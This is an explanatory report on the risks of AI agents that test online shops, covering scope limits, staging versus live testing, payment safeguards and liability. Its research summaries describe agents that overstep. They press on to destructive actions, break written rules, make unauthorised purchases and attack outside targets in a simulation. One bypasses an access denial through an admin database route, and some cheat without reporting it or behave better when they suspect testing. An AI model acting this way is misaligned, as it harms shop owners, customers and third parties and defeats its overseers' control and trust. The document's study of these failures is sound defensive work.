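Agents also miss unstated limits in ordinary computer work. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 desktop tasks that each contained a problem. One task told the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder held two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted all the files. Another model judged whether each agent showed intent to continue despite the problem, which the researchers call blind goal-directedness, and whether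 it fully carried out the unwanted action. On average, agents showed this intent in 80.8% of tasks and completed the action in 41.3%. The judge model agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

Some of the tasks were impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. After failing in the graphical tool, agents tried powerful system commands and sometimes left the machine unable to start. This is worrying for web testing because a testing agent looks for things that don't work, so it encounters failures more often than a shopping agent does. However, Shayegani and colleagues had refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced such behaviour, so the 80.8% isn't an estimate of how often agents do this in everyday use.

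OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, had already covered deliberate misuse, attacks hidden in the agent's environment, and misbehaviour without an attacker. Shayegani and colleagues describe this last category as occasional mistakes caused by limited ability or flawed reasoning.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later benchmark that uses OS-Harm's definition of harm but gives agents only harmless instructions. Six agents caused harm on its 300 tasks 3.8 times as often, on average, as on OS-Harm. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the harm rate fell substantially. Agents seem to recognise a harmful request more easily than a harmful consequence, so they may miss the risk of an unwanted purchase when told to "explore the checkout".

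Ding and colleagues ran each of these tasks three times, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one run on 73.0% of them. If the runs of a task are independent, the rate for a single run is between 35% and 73%. About half of the tasks involved dangers such as phishing pages, which an agent testing its operator's own shop should rarely encounter. In the other tasks, the agent itself starts the harm, for instance by forwarding a document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 62.4% of those tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 40.4%.

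Ding and colleagues also found that models usually refuse a task within the first few steps, if at all, and rarely reconsider later. An exploratory session can last hundreds of steps, and the agent may not reach the order button until near the end.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's harm rate rose from 73.0% when it worked alone to 92.7% when GPT-5 divided each task into parts and Claude carried them out. The researchers attribute the rise to the parts hiding the purpose of the whole task. Some of it may be due to the step limit, which was 25 for the combined system and 15 for Claude alone. PinATA, the testing agent by Chevrot and colleagues, divides its work in a similar way. Developers of such systems should probably give the scope statement to the agent that acts as well as the one that plans.

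### Limits written into the prompt

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether web agents can finish a task without breaking written rules. It gave 375 tasks to three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the tasks were in GitLab, a platform for software projects, or SuiteCRM, a system for customer records, and only eight were in a shop's back office. The rules included asking before deleting a record and staying out of certain pages. The prompt included the rules at every step, but nothing stopped the agents from breaking them.

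On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, and 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. A simulated user approved every request for permission, so asking would hardly have hindered the agents. In about 70% of the violations, they still failed to ask or improvised, for example by inventing data.

The share of tasks that agents completed within the rules fell from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with five or more, while the overall completion rate stayed almost level. Most of this fall can be explained by there being more rules to break, rather than by long lists confusing agents. If agents completed about 24.3% of tasks in both groups, they kept a single rule in about 75% of the tasks they completed. With the same independent chance of keeping each of five rules, they would keep all five about 24% of the time ($0.75^5$). The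 actual figure was about 29%. The shop's owner therefore has little reason to shorten her scope statement, since omitting a limit is unlikely to make an agent respect it more.

General warnings help too. Shayegani and colleagues added a prompt that told agents to pause before each step and consider the context, including safety and feasibility. Claude Opus 4's rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. But some agents recognised a risk and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the file permissions in its task were insecure, named a safer setting, then applied the insecure one.

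The agents in both studies are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has newer figures from tasks closer to web testing. OpenAI placed its models in realistic applications for browsing, email, messaging and sales, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. Every task could be completed safely. The models did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to get the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

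| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

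For transactions, adding the policy to the older model helped about as much as switching to the newer one. Adding it to Astra helped much less, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. With both the newer model and the policy, about one task in 23 still ended in an unauthorised transaction, the kind of failure the shop's owner fears. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so an ordinary checkout test may well have a lower rate.

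The best evidence for stating limits explicitly comes from another experiment in the same card. OpenAI reports that AISI put Astra in a simulation of a hard security exercise, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet's responses, so Astra couldn't reach anyone real. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

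One change to the instructions cut the rate by a factor of about thirty. The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on only two failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated, and nobody yet knows how much this affected its actions. It might be more careful in a real environment, or it might mistake a real environment for a simulated one, as Anthropic's models had done.

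In AISI's simulation, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. Developers who run tests overnight shouldn't have the program answer the agent's questions with a generic "please continue", because the agent may treat the reply as approval and proceed.

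### Better behaviour and greater ability

Supporters of instruction can argue that overstepping will fade as models improve. Sceptics can reply that a more capable model finds more ways to overstep. Both may be right, because the chance of a harmful overstep is the chance that the agent tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds:

$$P(\text{overstep}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

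Better training can make an agent less likely to form a bad plan, while greater ability makes it more likely to carry one out. In tests by Shayegani and colleagues, Llama-3.2-11B, a small model from Meta, planned to press on when it should have stopped in 88.8% of tasks but managed it in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 planned to do so in 63.3% of tasks and succeeded in 38.9%. It formed fewer bad plans than Llama but completed more of them overall, because it carried out about three in five, compared with Llama's one in five. Levy and colleagues saw a related effect in the weakest of their three agents, which completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without breaking a rule. They attribute this small gap to the agent seldom getting far enough for the rules to apply, rather than to safer behaviour.

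OpenAI's results suggest that Astra's better behaviour mostly outweighed the added risk from its being more capable than Sol. In one test of how models react to a barrier, such as an "access denied" error in a workplace application, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security puzzles and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did, even though it solved the real puzzle only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI ran both tests at the highest reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards.

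AISI found the opposite in its own simulations, reporting on 28 September 2026 that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack takes many steps, so Astra may have the skill and persistence to carry out plans that earlier models couldn't. The tests also offered different temptations, a planted shortcut in one and a whole simulated internet in the other. A model can evidently improve on one kind of overstep and get worse on another, so a good score on forbidden shortcuts is weak evidence of whether an agent will contact strangers.

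The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions whether some of Astra's apparently better behaviour is good news, and treats it as a possible warning sign. One reason for caution is that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests weak evidence either way.

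OpenAI has partly addressed the concern that Astra may seem better behaved than Sol only because it recognises tests. It replayed the last turn of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. OpenAI reports 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had expressed awareness of a test. The models may have recognised other tests without saying so, but the result makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement.

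One of Astra's flags came from a task much like a web tester's. A user had asked it to add fake users to a staging workspace for testing. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to write the users directly into the database, which nobody had approved. A real customer could not have done this, so a test based on those users might miss a fault in the normal route.

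The owner can't rely on the agent to report its own oversteps. In July 2026, AISI wrote that every model it had tested for cheating, which it defines as a kind of out-of-scope action, had tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Under the shop's scope statement, the agent must report any overstep first, but the owner should also check the shop's own records of orders and messages.

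### A low rate over many runs

Suppose that a future agent oversteps in only one run in 1,000. If each run has the same probability $p$ of an overstep and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one overstep in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an agent oversteps in one run in 1,000, the chance of at least one overstep in 1,000 runs is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. An owner who tests her shop in four roles every night reaches 1,000 runs in 250 nights, so an overstep within the year is more likely than not. To keep the chance below 1% over those 250 nights, she would need an agent that oversteps in no more than about one run in 100,000.

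When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with Astra, about one in 1,600 drew a serious flag. If each nightly test run carried the same risk, the chance of at least one serious overstep in 1,000 runs would be about 47%. The comparison is rough because these were coding tasks and OpenAI replayed only the last turn of each, whereas a whole exploratory session gives the agent many more chances to go wrong.

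Real runs aren't independent either, since the agent visits the same pages every night. If one shop in ten has a confusing button that leads to an unwanted order in 1% of runs, and the other nine have no such problem, the average rate is still one in 1,000. But the risk over 1,000 runs is almost 100% for the shop with the button and zero for the others. An owner can't tell from the average which kind of shop she has, but she would learn more from a few hundred trial runs on a copy of her own shop.

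How much a rare overstep matters depends on what the agent does. Visiting the courier's login page once a year does no harm, but cancelling a single booking, as in the gym waitlist case, harms someone who never agreed to the test.

### What a study of web testers would have to measure

None of these studies asked an agent to explore a web application for faults within a written scope, and some of the behaviour they count as failure can be part of a tester's job. In OpenAI's test with barriers, an agent failed if it looked for a way around an "access denied" message. But a testing agent told to check whether a customer can reach the administrator's pages should try more than one route. The right number of attempts depends on the scope, so researchers have to state the scope before they can count violations.

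A useful experiment could use a copy of an online shop with known faults, with stand-ins for the courier, support chat and payment provider that record every request. One group of agents would receive only the charter "explore the checkout and report faults", a second would also receive the scope statement, and a third would get the statement without the reasons for its rules. The researchers would count orders, messages and visits to other sites from the servers' records instead of the agents' reports. They should run short and long sessions, because an agent that keeps to its scope for 40 steps may not do so for 500.

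They would also have to count the faults each agent finds, because an agent could stay within scope just by stopping at the first page. Levy and colleagues' measure for tasks could be adapted to credit an agent with a fault only if it broke no rule in that session.

A few hundred runs in each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 12% and 0.4% in AISI's simulation. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent oversteps in fewer than one in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 independent runs without a single overstep, because an agent with exactly that rate would complete 3,000 runs without overstepping about 5% of the time. The copy would also have to be realistic enough that the agent doesn't treat it as a test, or the result might not hold in a live shop.

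## Whether confinement hides the faults that testing is meant to find

Testing on a copy of the shop protects real customers from the agent's mistakes, but it can also hide faults in the live shop. *Your Staging Environment Is Lying to You* (2019), an engineer's blog post, describes an outside service that the engineer's company relied on. The service's sandbox returned amounts as integers, but the live version returned them as text strings, so the staging copy had confirmed a wrong assumption about the data type.

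### What a copy can miss

The copy of the shop differs from the live shop in at least three ways. Its customers are invented, so they may not include anyone who opened an account years ago, before the shop asked for a phone number. It has its own configuration, so it works even if somebody mistypes the live shop's payment key, the code that links the shop to its payment account. And its stand-ins for outside services may be out of date.

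Chrome for Developers' *How P2ER built a high-trust environment for agentic coding* (2026) reports that P2ER, a digital agency, found that invented data "often hid integration flaws" that a human tester would have noticed immediately. The agency's clients include hotel companies, whose prices change constantly. Google published the account to promote its own browser tool and does not say how many faults were hidden.

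Payment sandboxes also have known gaps. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, sandbox payments don't pass through real banks or card networks, and Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default. A sandbox test therefore can't reveal that a real bank declines a valid card, or that a customer never gets Stripe's receipt.

A video from the publisher O'Reilly on testing in production makes the stronger claim that staging catches only the easy bugs, those that developers predicted or have seen before.

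*An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) gives some support to the view that confinement hides faults. The researchers examined 119 bug reports from users of Eclipse (a programming tool), OpenOffice (an office suite) and Nuxeo (a web content management system). They attributed 30% of the faults to poor testing and judged the other 83 (70%) inherently hard to find before release. About 78% of those 83 depended on something in the user's environment, such as a file or an operating system.

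But testers could have created the conditions for all but two of the 83 faults beforehand. The most common reason the faults were hard to find was that there were too many combinations to try. Others depended on undocumented cases. One Eclipse add-on, for example, failed on folders whose names ended in a space, which testers could have reproduced in the office if they had thought of it. An agent exploring a copy of a site might find more faults like this, because it can try unusual inputs all night.

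The 70% also covers only faults that users had reported, so it leaves out those that testing had already caught. Only Nuxeo is a web application. Gazzola (2017), in *Field Testing of Software Applications*, expects systems with many simultaneous users to have more faults that testers can't reproduce, and a busy online shop is such a system.

### WebProber on 120 live sites

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Web Testing*, let a testing agent loose on live websites. Their system, WebProber, works in three stages:

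1. A prompt tells the agent which faults are common on this type of website. The researchers improved the prompt in rounds, running the agent, checking its findings by hand, and having a language model rewrite the prompt with the new faults in mind.
2. The agent explores the site by clicking, typing and scrolling, and chooses each action from a screenshot.
3. A model reads the full record of the session and writes a report of the faults.

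WebProber used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, in all three stages. The researchers ran it on the personal websites of 120 academics and confirmed 29 usability issues.

However, 85% of the faults WebProber reported were false. If the 29 confirmed issues were the other 15%, it made about 190 reports, and about 160 were wrong. The software that controlled the browser caused most of the false reports. For example, its security settings often prevented PDFs from opening, and the agent reported this as a fault in the website. The prompt for the final stage may have made the problem worse, since it included an instruction not to be afraid to make assumptions.

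To estimate what WebProber missed, the researchers searched 80 of the sites by hand and found 32 faults. WebProber had found 19 of them, or 59%. Most of the faults it missed were several pages deep. The agent explored each site only once and often stopped before reaching them.

An agent can miss many faults on a live site too. In *WebTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing agents, most models found no more than a quarter of the defects. GPT-5.1 found 33.3%, but only 25.8% of its reports were correct. WebTestPilot, by Teoh and colleagues, did far better on its own benchmark, where it worked from written requirements. With a weaker agent, an owner might find more faults by running longer sessions on a copy of the shop than by moving to the live one.

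WebProber most often found broken or misdirected links. On one site, a "Read more here" button under a research project opened a different paper. An agent that can't leave the site can't fully check such a link. A later HEAD request wouldn't detect the error, because the wrong paper loads normally. That requires opening the outside page and comparing it with the description.

This is a good argument for letting the agent read outside pages, but a weak one for testing on the live site, because a copy would have the same wrong link. The shop's owner could have a script save the text of every page the copy links to and give it to the agent. The agent could then spot a wrong page without opening the courier's site in its browser.

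Ye and colleagues report no purchase or other harm, but this is only mildly reassuring for a shop, because most academics' websites sell nothing. One version of the prompt asked the agent to look for broken forms, and trying a contact form on a live site may send its owner a message. The researchers don't discuss whether the owners had agreed to the tests.

### The limits of one confined agent

Base44, a service for building applications with AI, runs its testing agent in an environment separate from the live application. The agent can't make real payments, so it tests a checkout only as far as the payment step. It also can't upload files or read the one-time codes that some sites send by email or text. Base44 signs it in automatically, so it can't test the login process. Each run also starts with no earlier data, as it would for a new visitor, which could hide a fault that affects only returning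 customers.

Some of these limits come from how Base44 built its product, and other confined agents don't have them. Kentico's agent, for instance, followed a confirmation link from a captured email. A confined agent can also go past the payment step if the developer connects a payment sandbox.

If one of these limits stops the agent from finishing a test, Base44 shows a separate status and explains that the application isn't at fault. A similar status might have prevented many of WebProber's false reports about PDFs.

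### Keeping the live tests small

Supporters of confinement can accept that testing on a copy of the site misses some faults and still do most of their testing there. They can start by making the copy more realistic. P2ER did this by giving its agents real, changing prices inside the staging environment and a separate clone of the database for each task. The software company Lucid built a test environment with exactly the same structure as its live one, and its *Oh, the Things Preprod Can Do* (2016) describes how this let staff find and quickly fix configuration problems and communication failures between services.

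A team can look for the remaining faults by testing the live site under tight limits. Google's Web Security Scanner, a crawler that looks for security faults, is a useful model. Google Cloud's *Use Web Security Scanner* recommends scanning test environments, but adds that live scans are useful because even small differences between the test and live sites can introduce vulnerabilities. The scanner's weekly scans of live sites run without logging in and send only GET requests, so they don't submit forms.

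Fuller scans, which fill in fields and press buttons, are riskier. Google Cloud's *Overview of Web Security Scanner* warns that such a scan could post test comments on every article of a live blog. It advises running these scans in a test environment or with an account without access to harmful operations. Developers can also mark individual buttons that the scanner must not press.

Even read-only access can change a site. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe Facebook's system of bots that simulate users on its real infrastructure. They distinguish bots that can only observe from bots that can act, and note that opening a message may mark it as read. In the shop, an agent signed in to a colleague's account could clear the "new order" notices by looking at them, so read-only tests are safer without a login.

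They also can't get far into a checkout, because filling a basket normally requires a POST request. alexanderop's explore-qa got slightly further on a live German shop, where it filled a basket without logging in.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases and job applications, on 144 live websites. Before each test, a person completed the task and identified the final request that would put it into effect. The agent then worked on the real site while a program blocked and recorded only that request. In trial runs by people, the program blocked the right request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

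Blocking the request that submits the order would let the agent test the shop's live checkout with its real configuration and current delivery prices. The blocked request would also show what the shop was about to receive, including any wrong amount. But the agent would never see the confirmation page or the receipt.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim the method makes arbitrary browsing safe. They left out tasks with several irreversible steps and tasks with real payments that they had no safe way to block. Their agents also had a set task, whereas an exploring agent might find an express-payment button that nobody had listed.

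Testing what happens after an order on the live shop requires placing a real order. The owner could create an account called "TEST, DO NOT PACK", give it a voucher she has issued, and warn the warehouse. A person could watch the agent place one order, check that the order reaches the courier correctly, and cancel it. The owner should also tell her suppliers. HCLSoftware's *Best practices for running a security scan in a production environment* warns that live scans can trigger transactions with outside services and incur costs.

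The table compares the three settings for the shop. In the "read-only" setting, the agent has no login and cannot submit forms, but it may open outside links.

| Fault | Staging copy | Live, read-only | Live, with changes | What could go wrong on the live shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discount code applies twice after the customer goes back a page | Yes | No | Yes | The agent uses up a customer's code |
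| A cancelled order gets no refund | Yes, with simulated payments | No | Yes | Staff pack the order before the agent cancels it |
| The tracking link opens the wrong page | Yes, if the agent gets the linked page's text | Yes | Yes | With changes allowed, the agent submits the courier's claim form |
| Boots worth €89 are on sale for €8.90 | Only if the copy uses current prices | Yes | Yes | The agent's visits distort the owner's statistics |
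| The live payment key is wrong | No | No | Yes | The agent pays with a saved card |
| The courier has changed how it sends delivery prices | Not if the stand-in is out of date | Only if a public page shows the prices | Yes | An order books a real collection |
| The checkout rejects very old accounts | Only if the copy includes one | No | Yes, with an old test account | With a real customer's account, the agent sees or alters personal data |
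| A real bank declines a valid card | No | No | Only with a real payment | Money moves |

The last fault seems to be the best reason to let the agent buy something. But Stripe warns that its services agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details, so a shop that uses Stripe shouldn't run this test, with or without an agent. The owner can instead track how many genuine payments fail after each new version of the checkout.

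### Measuring the gap and choosing the risk

The owner can estimate how many faults a copy of her shop hides by trying to reproduce on it every fault that customers reported over the past year. Suppose that 36 of 40 appear on the copy, three more are visible to a read-only agent on the live shop, and the last appears only after a real order. Keeping the agent on the copy would then hide one in ten of the reported faults, and read-only tests on the live shop would find three of those four. The count would miss faults that no customer reported.

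Whether to let the agent place live orders to look for that last kind of fault depends on how much risk the site's owner accepts. A shop with three orders a day might reasonably wait for a customer to complain, but a ticket seller that earns most of its income in one morning might accept a few unwanted bookings the night before to avoid a checkout failure when sales open. Owners can accept that risk for their own businesses, but not for couriers or customers who never agreed to the test.

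## Where an unplanned purchase should be stopped, and who pays for it

Suppose an agent testing the live shop misreads the delivery page and presses "Continue", which places an order on a saved card. The agent's own safeguards have failed, but the shop, its payment provider and the card issuer all handle the order before any money moves, and any of them could refuse it.

### From the click to the card issuer

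The browser sends the order to the shop's server, which records it, reserves the boots and sends the payment provider a request to charge the card. The provider identifies the shop by the payment key in the server's settings. It passes the request through a card network to the issuer, usually a bank, which approves or declines it within seconds. The server then confirms the order and notifies the warehouse.

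| Who handles the order | What they can check | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Program that runs the agent | The task, the page and the click | Whether the model has read the page correctly |
| Shop | The account, items, address and total | What the agent's instructions were |
| Payment provider | The shop's key, the card and the amount | Whether an order made with a live key was only a test |
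| Card issuer | The seller, the amount and the card's limits | Why the order was placed, and usually what was in it |

Only the program that runs the agent has access to the task, so only it can check the order against the task. The card issuer can enforce a spending limit exactly, but it will approve any mistaken order within that limit.

When the owner tests her own shop, the best place for a final check is probably her server, which could hold every order from the test customer's account before asking for payment. This would work whichever button the agent pressed, but not if the agent checked out as a guest. She can't add such a rule to other shops, so there she has to rely on card limits.

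### Payment test mode and how it fails

A payment provider such as Stripe gives each shop one set of keys for real payments and another for tests. If the shop's server uses a test key, the provider simulates the card network and the bank. Developers pay with test card numbers that the provider publishes. Some always succeed, and others imitate a declined or expired card. QA.tech's *How do you test a checkout flow with AI?* describes a commercial testing agent that pays with a test card, then opens the confirmation email in its own inbox to check the order number, items and total.

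On Stripe, the result depends on both the key and the card:

| Shop's key | Card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Test card | Simulated payment |
| Test | Real card | Declined |
| Live | Test card | Declined |
| Live | Real card, typed in or saved | Real charge |

A real charge therefore takes two mistakes, using a live key and using a real card. An agent that has only test cards can't spend money through a live card form, although it may report the declined payment as a fault.

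A saved card removes this protection because the agent doesn't have to type anything. Suppose a developer copies the live customer database into the staging environment. The saved cards don't work with the test key, so the checkout shows errors. If a colleague copies the live key as well to clear the errors, the agent can charge real customers. Stripe's keys contain the word "test" or "live", so the program that starts each session can check the key and exit if it is live.

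Test mode also covers only payments that go through Stripe. If the shop accepts gift cards, store credit or payment on delivery, orders paid that way never reach Stripe, and the warehouse may pack them.

QA.tech also recommends scheduled checkout tests on the live shop to catch faults in the payment gateway or the stock records. It doesn't explain how the agent should pay. A live gateway would normally decline a test card, so the test has to stop before payment or use real money.

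### Card limits

If an agent does need a working card, the owner can limit what it could lose. A single-use card is a card number that stops working after one purchase. A spending cap makes the issuer decline anything above a set amount. If each card has its own cap on total spending, the most the agents can spend is

$$\text{maximum loss} = \text{number of cards} \times \text{cap per card}$$

If twenty parallel sessions each have a card with a $50 limit, they can spend $1,000 in total. Sharing one card reduces that to $50, but only if the cap covers all spending on the card. With a limit of $50 *per purchase*, twenty sessions could still spend $1,000 by making one purchase each, and a monthly cap of $50 allows $600 over a year.

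The shared card may reduce the average loss only slightly. If each of twenty sessions has an independent 1% chance of making one unwanted $50 purchase, the average loss is $10 with separate cards ($20 \times 0.01 \times \$50$) and about $9.10 with the shared card ($\$50 \times (1-0.99^{20})$). The shared card helps most when the sessions fail together. If the same confusing button leads all twenty agents to make the purchase, the loss is $1,000 with separate cards and $50 with the shared card.

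But after one unwanted purchase on the shared card, the other nineteen sessions get declined payments that look like faults, and the statement doesn't show which session spent the money. The owner could avoid the larger loss and still identify the session responsible by giving each session its own card and drawing all the cards on one account that holds $50. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends a separate account with a limited balance for shopping agents. The bank must also refuse overdrafts, or spending could exceed the balance.

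Card limits don't prevent an agent from agreeing to pay later. One agent secured a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos, and no card limit would have stopped it if the organisers had sent an invoice. A single-use card blocks the second payment for a subscription, but the seller may still claim that the customer owes it.

### Services that charge by use

Some outside services charge money without any checkout. The Replit user whose application exhausted its free Amadeus quota expected a large bill. An address lookup in the shop can also run up charges. Suppose it costs one cent per request and sends a request for every character typed. If four agents each type fifty addresses of thirty characters every night, they send 6,000 requests, which cost the owner $60 a night.

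A capped card is little help here because the service usually bills after use. The card may decline the charge, but the owner still owes the money. She needs a limit at the service itself, such as a separate test key with a quota of 1,000 requests a night, after which the service refuses more. That would limit the cost to $10 a night. An alert isn't enough, because the agents keep typing while she sleeps. If the service offers only alerts, her own server can count the requests and stop sending them at that limit.

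### A signed authorisation for each purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to give the shop and the payment companies some of the information they lack about what the user wants. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties have to check a signed authorisation instead of trusting the agent.

The authorisation has two parts, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's description of the basket. If anyone changes an item or a price, the hash no longer matches.

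When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The shop signs a description of the final basket and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model. The user reads them there and signs.
3. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase. The card network may verify the mandate too.
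4. The shop verifies the Checkout Mandate against the basket it signed. Its payment processor verifies that the credential belongs to that basket.
5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, which lets others recognise its signature, and limits on the purchase. The agent then fills a basket and signs the final mandates. The shop and the payment companies check these mandates against the user's limits, and this check must run in ordinary program code even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so it can't use one approval for several baskets.

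Under these rules, Operator would have needed Fowler's signature before it could buy the eggs. The requirement doesn't depend on the agent recognising a purchase, unlike a confirmation prompt that the model decides when to show. But AP2 protects only purchases that go through it. A web-testing agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout looks like any other customer, so the shop has no reason to ask it for a mandate. The agent also drafts the mandates, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so a hurried user could sign a mandate with the wrong limits.

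### When accurate records don't settle the dispute

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, argued that good records may still not link a charge to the task. Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has recorded an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has recorded the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has recorded the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the instruction to the order.

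An unplanned purchase can happen because the user may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier. That access still works, but the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider and isn't passed to the shop.

Luitel proposes a task reference, a random identifier for one job that accompanies every request and appears in each company's records. The agent's provider turns the instruction into rules that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user approves them. The provider then signs a record linking those rules to the user's account, the agent and the reference. At checkout, the shop compares the order with the rules and refuses any order that breaks them, even though the agent has access to the account.

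AP2 already does part of this, since its open mandates carry limits that the shop must check. In the shirt case, there would be no mandate, so a shop that required one from every agent would refuse the order. The criticism applies most to shops that accept an ordinary login, but a task reference would be hard to enforce there too. An agent that behaves like a human customer wouldn't send a reference, and the shop can't refuse every customer who doesn't send one.

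The idea works well for testing agents that identify themselves. A shop can easily check a rule like "no purchase", though "explore the checkout" is too vague to enforce. Luitel also points out that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with delegated access to keep real-time records, but according to Luitel it wouldn't expressly require evidence that links the different companies' systems.

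### Who bears the loss

If the agent orders from the owner's own shop, she is both buyer and seller, so she can cancel the order and refund herself. She may lose only a processing fee and some warehouse time. The loss is harder to recover when the agent buys from somebody else.

In the United States, the rules depend on how the agent paid. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that a transfer is unauthorised under this regulation if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone who was given the card or other means of access by the consumer. A legal alert on Mondaq applies the rule to AI agents and concludes that the law presumes a payment authorised once the consumer has handed over credentials, even if the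 consumer never intended it. The main exceptions are when the bank had been told that permission was withdrawn or had breached its own security procedures.

Banks may still bear some of the risk. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that Regulation E makes them liable for "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. This seems unlikely to cover an agent's mistaken order, because the bank transferred exactly the amount the shop requested.

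A company usually can't rely on Regulation E, because *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits its coverage to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, whose liability rules also cover business cards, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by a person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. If an owner gave her agent a login with a saved card, the agent's purchase would probably not count as unauthorised, because the agent appeared to the seller to have her authority.

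Banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's own, according to a November 2026 Kiplinger article. The article compares the agent to someone who borrows the customer's credit card and buys the wrong thing. Its main source, Aaron Painter, runs the identity-verification company Nametag and so has an interest in calling for stricter checks, but his account of the banks' position fits the rules.

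Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against agents' mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as a future service, limited to US cards and to agents registered with the company. The agent must also have sent American Express the purchase intent that the customer approved. The customer must first try to return the item, and American Express may reject a claim if the intent was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

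These terms suit an agent that was asked to buy black boots and bought brown ones. They would hardly help with a testing agent that was told to buy nothing, because the order would have no approved purchase to deviate from. Fowler would have had the same problem, because he asked Operator only to find eggs.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even if an agent spends nothing, it may enter a site whose owner doesn't want it there. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such access in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the site's public pages. Amazon alleged that Comet did neither. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using its agents in customers' accounts.

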